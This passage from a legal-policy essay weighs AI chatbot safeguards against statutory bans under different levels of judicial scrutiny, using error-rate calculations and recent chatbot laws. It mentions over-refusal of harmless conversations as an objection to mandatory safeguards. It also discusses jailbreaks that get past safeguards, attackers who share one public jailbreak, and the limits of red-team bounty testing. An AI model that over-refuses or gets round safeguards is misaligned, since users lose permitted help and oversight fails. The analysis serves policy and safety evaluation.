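Under the middle test, the state does not have to show that the safeguard is worse than the ban, so in practice the challenger would have to produce the safeguard's figures. The relevant comparison is between the safeguard alone and the safeguard with the ban. Adding the ban to the first safeguard prevents another 40 harmful replies but blocks about 791,000 more of teenagers' harmless conversations, or roughly 20,000 for each harmful reply prevented. Adding it to the improved safeguard prevents only four harmful replies and blocks about 200,000 harmless conversations for each one.

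A judge might uphold the first ban because it protects 32 more vulnerable teenagers, but the second protects only four, so the state would find it much harder to argue that the lost conversations are necessary. A tenfold improvement could therefore matter more under the weaker test than under strict scrutiny, where the first safeguard may already be enough to defeat the ban. But no court has said how many lawful conversations a state may block to stop one harmful reply, and after *Paxton* a challenger should expect judges to give the state some latitude.

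### Rational-basis review

If the judge decides that the output is not speech, or that the ban regulates only how a product works, neither error rate matters. Even if the safeguard were perfect, the state would still have several conceivable justifications for the ban. Legislators could suppose, without evidence, that companies might weaken the safeguard later or that long conversations with a chatbot keep teenagers from their friends.

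### When one success could be catastrophic

Suppose Congress bans public access to any model that could give substantial help in making a biological weapon. Each year 20 determined people seek that help. The ban stops 80 per cent of them, and the rest get in through someone else's account. The two safeguards stop 95 and 99.5 per cent of them. These percentages count people who fail after repeated attempts, not blocked messages.

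| | Expected number who succeed | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Ban alone | 4 | 99% |
| Safeguard alone | 1 | 64% |
| Ban and safeguard | 0.2 | 18% |
| Improved safeguard alone | 0.1 | 10% |
| Ban and improved safeguard | 0.02 | 2% |

The Court's tolerance for a few evaders in *Sable* does not apply to safeguards on biological weapons information, because one person who learns how to make such a weapon could kill people the safeguards were meant to protect.

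That does not mean the ban survives strict scrutiny, because some people would evade it too. If the judge compares each measure alone, the safeguard performs better in both versions. The argument for the ban is that Congress should use both measures, and Justice Breyer's approach in *Ashcroft* is most persuasive in this kind of case. Cutting the risk from 10 to 2 per cent is a large gain if the harm is mass death, whereas Justice Scalia's remark about marginal percentage points concerned video games. The Supreme Court's one example of a speech restriction that survived strict scrutiny concerned support for foreign terrorist organisations, so judges may also demand less proof where the danger is grave.

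The severity of a harm cannot justify every restriction, since almost any restriction would reduce the risk a little. Banning a whole model would also prevent millions of lawful uses. Congress might get nearly the same protection by restricting only detailed biological help, or by reserving it for vetted laboratories. To defend such a ban under strict scrutiny, the government would have to show why those narrower laws would not be enough.

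Under intermediate scrutiny, the tenfold improvement reduces what the ban adds from about 46 percentage points to about 8, which would probably still be enough to uphold it. The same improvement might lead a court to strike down a ban on companion chatbots, where it leaves only four teenagers for the law to protect. Under rational-basis review, the improvement again makes no difference.

These calculations treat the attackers as independent, but they may all rely on the same jailbreak posted online. They would then succeed or fail together. With the first safeguard, the chance that any attacker succeeds would fall from 64 per cent to 5 per cent, but if one got through, all 20 would.

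The low rates that matter here are also hard to establish by testing. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.5 per cent of attackers would succeed, a laboratory would need about 600 independent attackers to try and all fail. Anthropic's first bounty programme had about 183 active participants, none of whom found a universal jailbreak. Even if they were typical of real attackers, that result could rule out, with the same confidence, only success rates above about 1.6 per cent. At that rate, there is a 28 per cent chance that at least one of 20 attackers would succeed.

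A successful jailbreak is also not itself an attack. Suppose one successful jailbreak in 1,000 led to an attack that killed a million people. The first safeguard would then leave an expected 1,000 deaths a year, and the improved one 100. Testing a model cannot establish the one-in-1,000 figure, which depends on laboratories, materials and the skills of unidentified people. The lawyers would then argue more about that estimate than about the safeguard.

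### Where the comparison with home filters fails

Justice Kennedy preferred filters to COPA partly because parents controlled the filters. An AI safeguard belongs to the company whose product the law restricts. That company sets the safeguard's threshold for every family, can change it overnight, and holds the records of how the safeguard performs.

This weakens Kennedy's argument, which drew support from respect for parents' decisions. ITIF fairly criticizes the GUARD Act's ban for having no provision for parental consent. But a safeguard that a company sets for everyone gives parents no more choice than a ban does, unless it comes with parental controls.

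A chatbot company also has different incentives from a filter maker, whose product was protection, because it sells conversation and loses customers when it refuses them. It could run a strict setting during a lawsuit and relax it after winning. A judge could guard against this by requiring the company, as a condition of an injunction, to keep the safeguard at least as good as the version it tested.

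Under strict scrutiny, the state has the burden of proof even though the company has most of the evidence. In the COPA litigation, the government could buy filters and test them without the makers' help. A state can open test accounts on a chatbot service, but it needs the company's records to see how often real conversations turn dangerous. If the company withholds those records, the judge should not count the missing evidence against the state.

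A chatbot company's safeguard covers only its own service, unlike a filter on a child's computer. The California Legislature's *SB 1119* analysis cites an estimate of more than 100 companion apps in active use worldwide. Suppose the safeguard in the example covers 60 per cent of dangerous conversations and the other companies have none. Users would then receive 430 harmful replies, compared with 200 under the ban. With the improved version, they would still receive 403. To match the ban, the first safeguard would need to cover 84 per cent of dangerous conversations and the improved one 80 per cent. Extending the safeguard to more services would therefore prevent far more harmful replies than perfecting it.

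### A law that requires the safeguard

A challenger can reply that the state could require every company to run the safeguard and have it tested. This requirement would extend the safeguard's coverage, stop companies from quietly switching it off, and produce data a court could use. Breyer's complaint about imaginary alternatives is weaker when another state has already passed such a law.

California passed SB 243 in 2025, which requires companies to have a plan for preventing their companion chatbots from producing suicide and self-harm content. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that SB 1119 limits minors' time with chatbots and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. OpenAI supported the bill. According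 to a CalMatters summary, from July 2027 companies must also assess the risks to minors before they release a new or substantially changed chatbot, and submit to independent audits.

A challenger to another state's ban could cite these laws as less restrictive alternatives, but could not yet show how well they work.

A mandatory safeguard also restricts speech, so the state becomes responsible for its mistakes, as with library filters. Over-refusals, which hardly mattered in the challenge to the ban, would become a main objection. A detector with the first safeguard's error rates would send parents about 10,000 false alerts and 950 correct ones. Some of the false alerts would reveal conversations that a teenager had good reason to keep private. Still, an occasional false alert restricts far less speech than barring every teenager.

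### Evidence a judge could use

Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side that calls an expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help to decide the facts, rests on enough data, and applies reliable methods reliably to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested that judges consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether other experts have reviewed it, what its error rate is, what standards control its use, and how widely experts accept it. Judges are often less strict about evidence when deciding whether to grant a preliminary injunction, so a company's own declaration may count for more at that stage than at trial.

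The error rate in *Daubert* is that of the expert's method, not the safeguard. This matters because researchers often use a second model to grade answers as harmful or safe. Suppose a safeguard misses 1 per cent of 10,000 harmful requests, and the grading model catches all 100 misses but also marks 2 per cent of the safe answers as harmful. The expert would report a miss rate of about 3 per cent, three times the true rate. To correct the figure, people would have to check a random sample of the grades.

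A judge should not exclude a test merely because a company or a state paid for it. The government paid for Philip Stark's filter study, yet the challengers quoted it. Outside testers are more convincing if the company doesn't choose the prompts or decide which results they may publish. A judge can also appoint a neutral expert under Rule 706. Some test material, such as a working jailbreak for biological weapons, would have to stay under seal, but the other side's experts would still need to see it.

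Before testing, the two sides should agree on what they will count and what makes an answer harmful. SB 243 is an example of a law that leaves this out. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025), companies must report each year, from July 2027, how many times they referred users to crisis services. A high number could mean that a chatbot has many distressed users or that its detector is too sensitive, and the required report would not show how many distressed users the detector missed. Companies must use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal thoughts, but the Daily Journal's *SB 243 new safety rules for AI companion chatbots* notes that the law gives no guidance on which methods are suitable.

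The tests also need to cover the version people are using. A chatbot company can change its model, instructions or classifier in an afternoon, so each result should include the test date and version number, and the company should repeat the main tests after any substantial change.

### Which laws make reliability count

The way a legislature writes its law determines whether any of this evidence helps the company.

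| Design | Example | What a lower miss rate does for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Minnesota's nudification ban | Reduces the number of violations, but gives no defence |
| Recklessness | The GUARD Act's offences on self-harm and sexual material | Helps to show that it did not disregard the risk |
| Reasonable measures | SB 243, on sexual material for minors | Helps to show that its measures were reasonable |
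| Required protocol | SB 243, on suicide and self-harm | Very little |
| Numerical standard | None of the laws discussed here | Can decide whether it has complied |

New York's law, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), comes close to imposing strict liability. From January 2027 it forbids companies to offer 12 kinds of "unsafe" companion features to users they know are minors, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. The list includes encouraging self-harm, claiming to have human emotions and flattering the user. Companies must also check users' ages before offering such features to anyone. Good output safeguards are not a defence. If each harmful reply is a violation, the 50 that get past the first safeguard could cost the company $1.25 million, and the five that get past the improved one could cost $125,000. If one in 1,000 harmless conversations also contained flattery,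 the company could owe another $25 million.

The law defines an unsafe feature as a "design feature" that produces a forbidden output at any point. If a chatbot produces one in 10,000 conversations, the company could argue that this is a malfunction and not a design feature. If a judge agreed, the error rate would become central evidence. Measuring it would require clearer definitions, because two testers who disagree about what counts as flattery will report different rates for the same chatbot. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, told the Associated Press that several of the law's categories are broad or undefined (ABC News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026).

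Hawley's text would punish a company for offering a chatbot that it knows induces minors to harm themselves, or for recklessly disregarding that fact. Good test results would help the company's defence. But a company that measures a 5 per cent miss rate has created evidence that it knew about the problem. Refusing to test might be reckless, but a cautious lawyer could still advise against testing too thoroughly. Legislators could reduce this risk by protecting companies that test in good faith and fix the problems they find.

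Under one part of SB 243, a company that knows a user is a minor must take "reasonable measures" to stop its chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. A court could compare the company's miss rate with what its rivals achieve at a similar cost, so a 5 per cent rate might be reasonable this year but negligent once most of the industry has reached 0.5 per cent.

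For suicide and self-harm, the company must maintain and publish a protocol that includes referrals to crisis services. As enacted in 2025, the law sets no limit on how often the protocol may fail. A company that published its protocol could argue that it had complied even with a 60 per cent miss rate, while one that missed 1 per cent but published nothing would be in breach. A judge might respond that a protocol failing that often is not one "for preventing" such content, but the law doesn't clearly say so. People injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation. LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) records that the newer law amends the section containing both duties.

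SB 1119 requires a company's risk assessment to summarise the results of "any evaluation" of each harm the law covers, but it doesn't clearly make those results decisive. The wording may also leave the company free to choose an easy test. An earlier version of the bill required the attorney general to write rules on auditors' independence and procedures, and such rules could specify the tests.

A numerical standard would give measured reliability the most weight. A legislature could require, for example, a miss rate below 0.5 per cent and an over-refusal rate below 1 per cent on prompts that an independent laboratory keeps secret and replaces regularly. Including both rates would stop a company from passing by refusing everything. But companies would concentrate on whatever the test covers, and small companies would struggle to pay for the testing. The California State Assembly's *SB 1119*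 analysis records the American Innovators Network's complaint that even the existing bill would impose disproportionate costs on startups.

For companion chatbots, such a standard would work best as a safe harbour. A company would not be liable for the remaining misses if its current version met the standard and it promptly fixed reported faults. For biological weapons, meeting the standard should not be enough, because no practical number of testers could show that the remaining risk is small.
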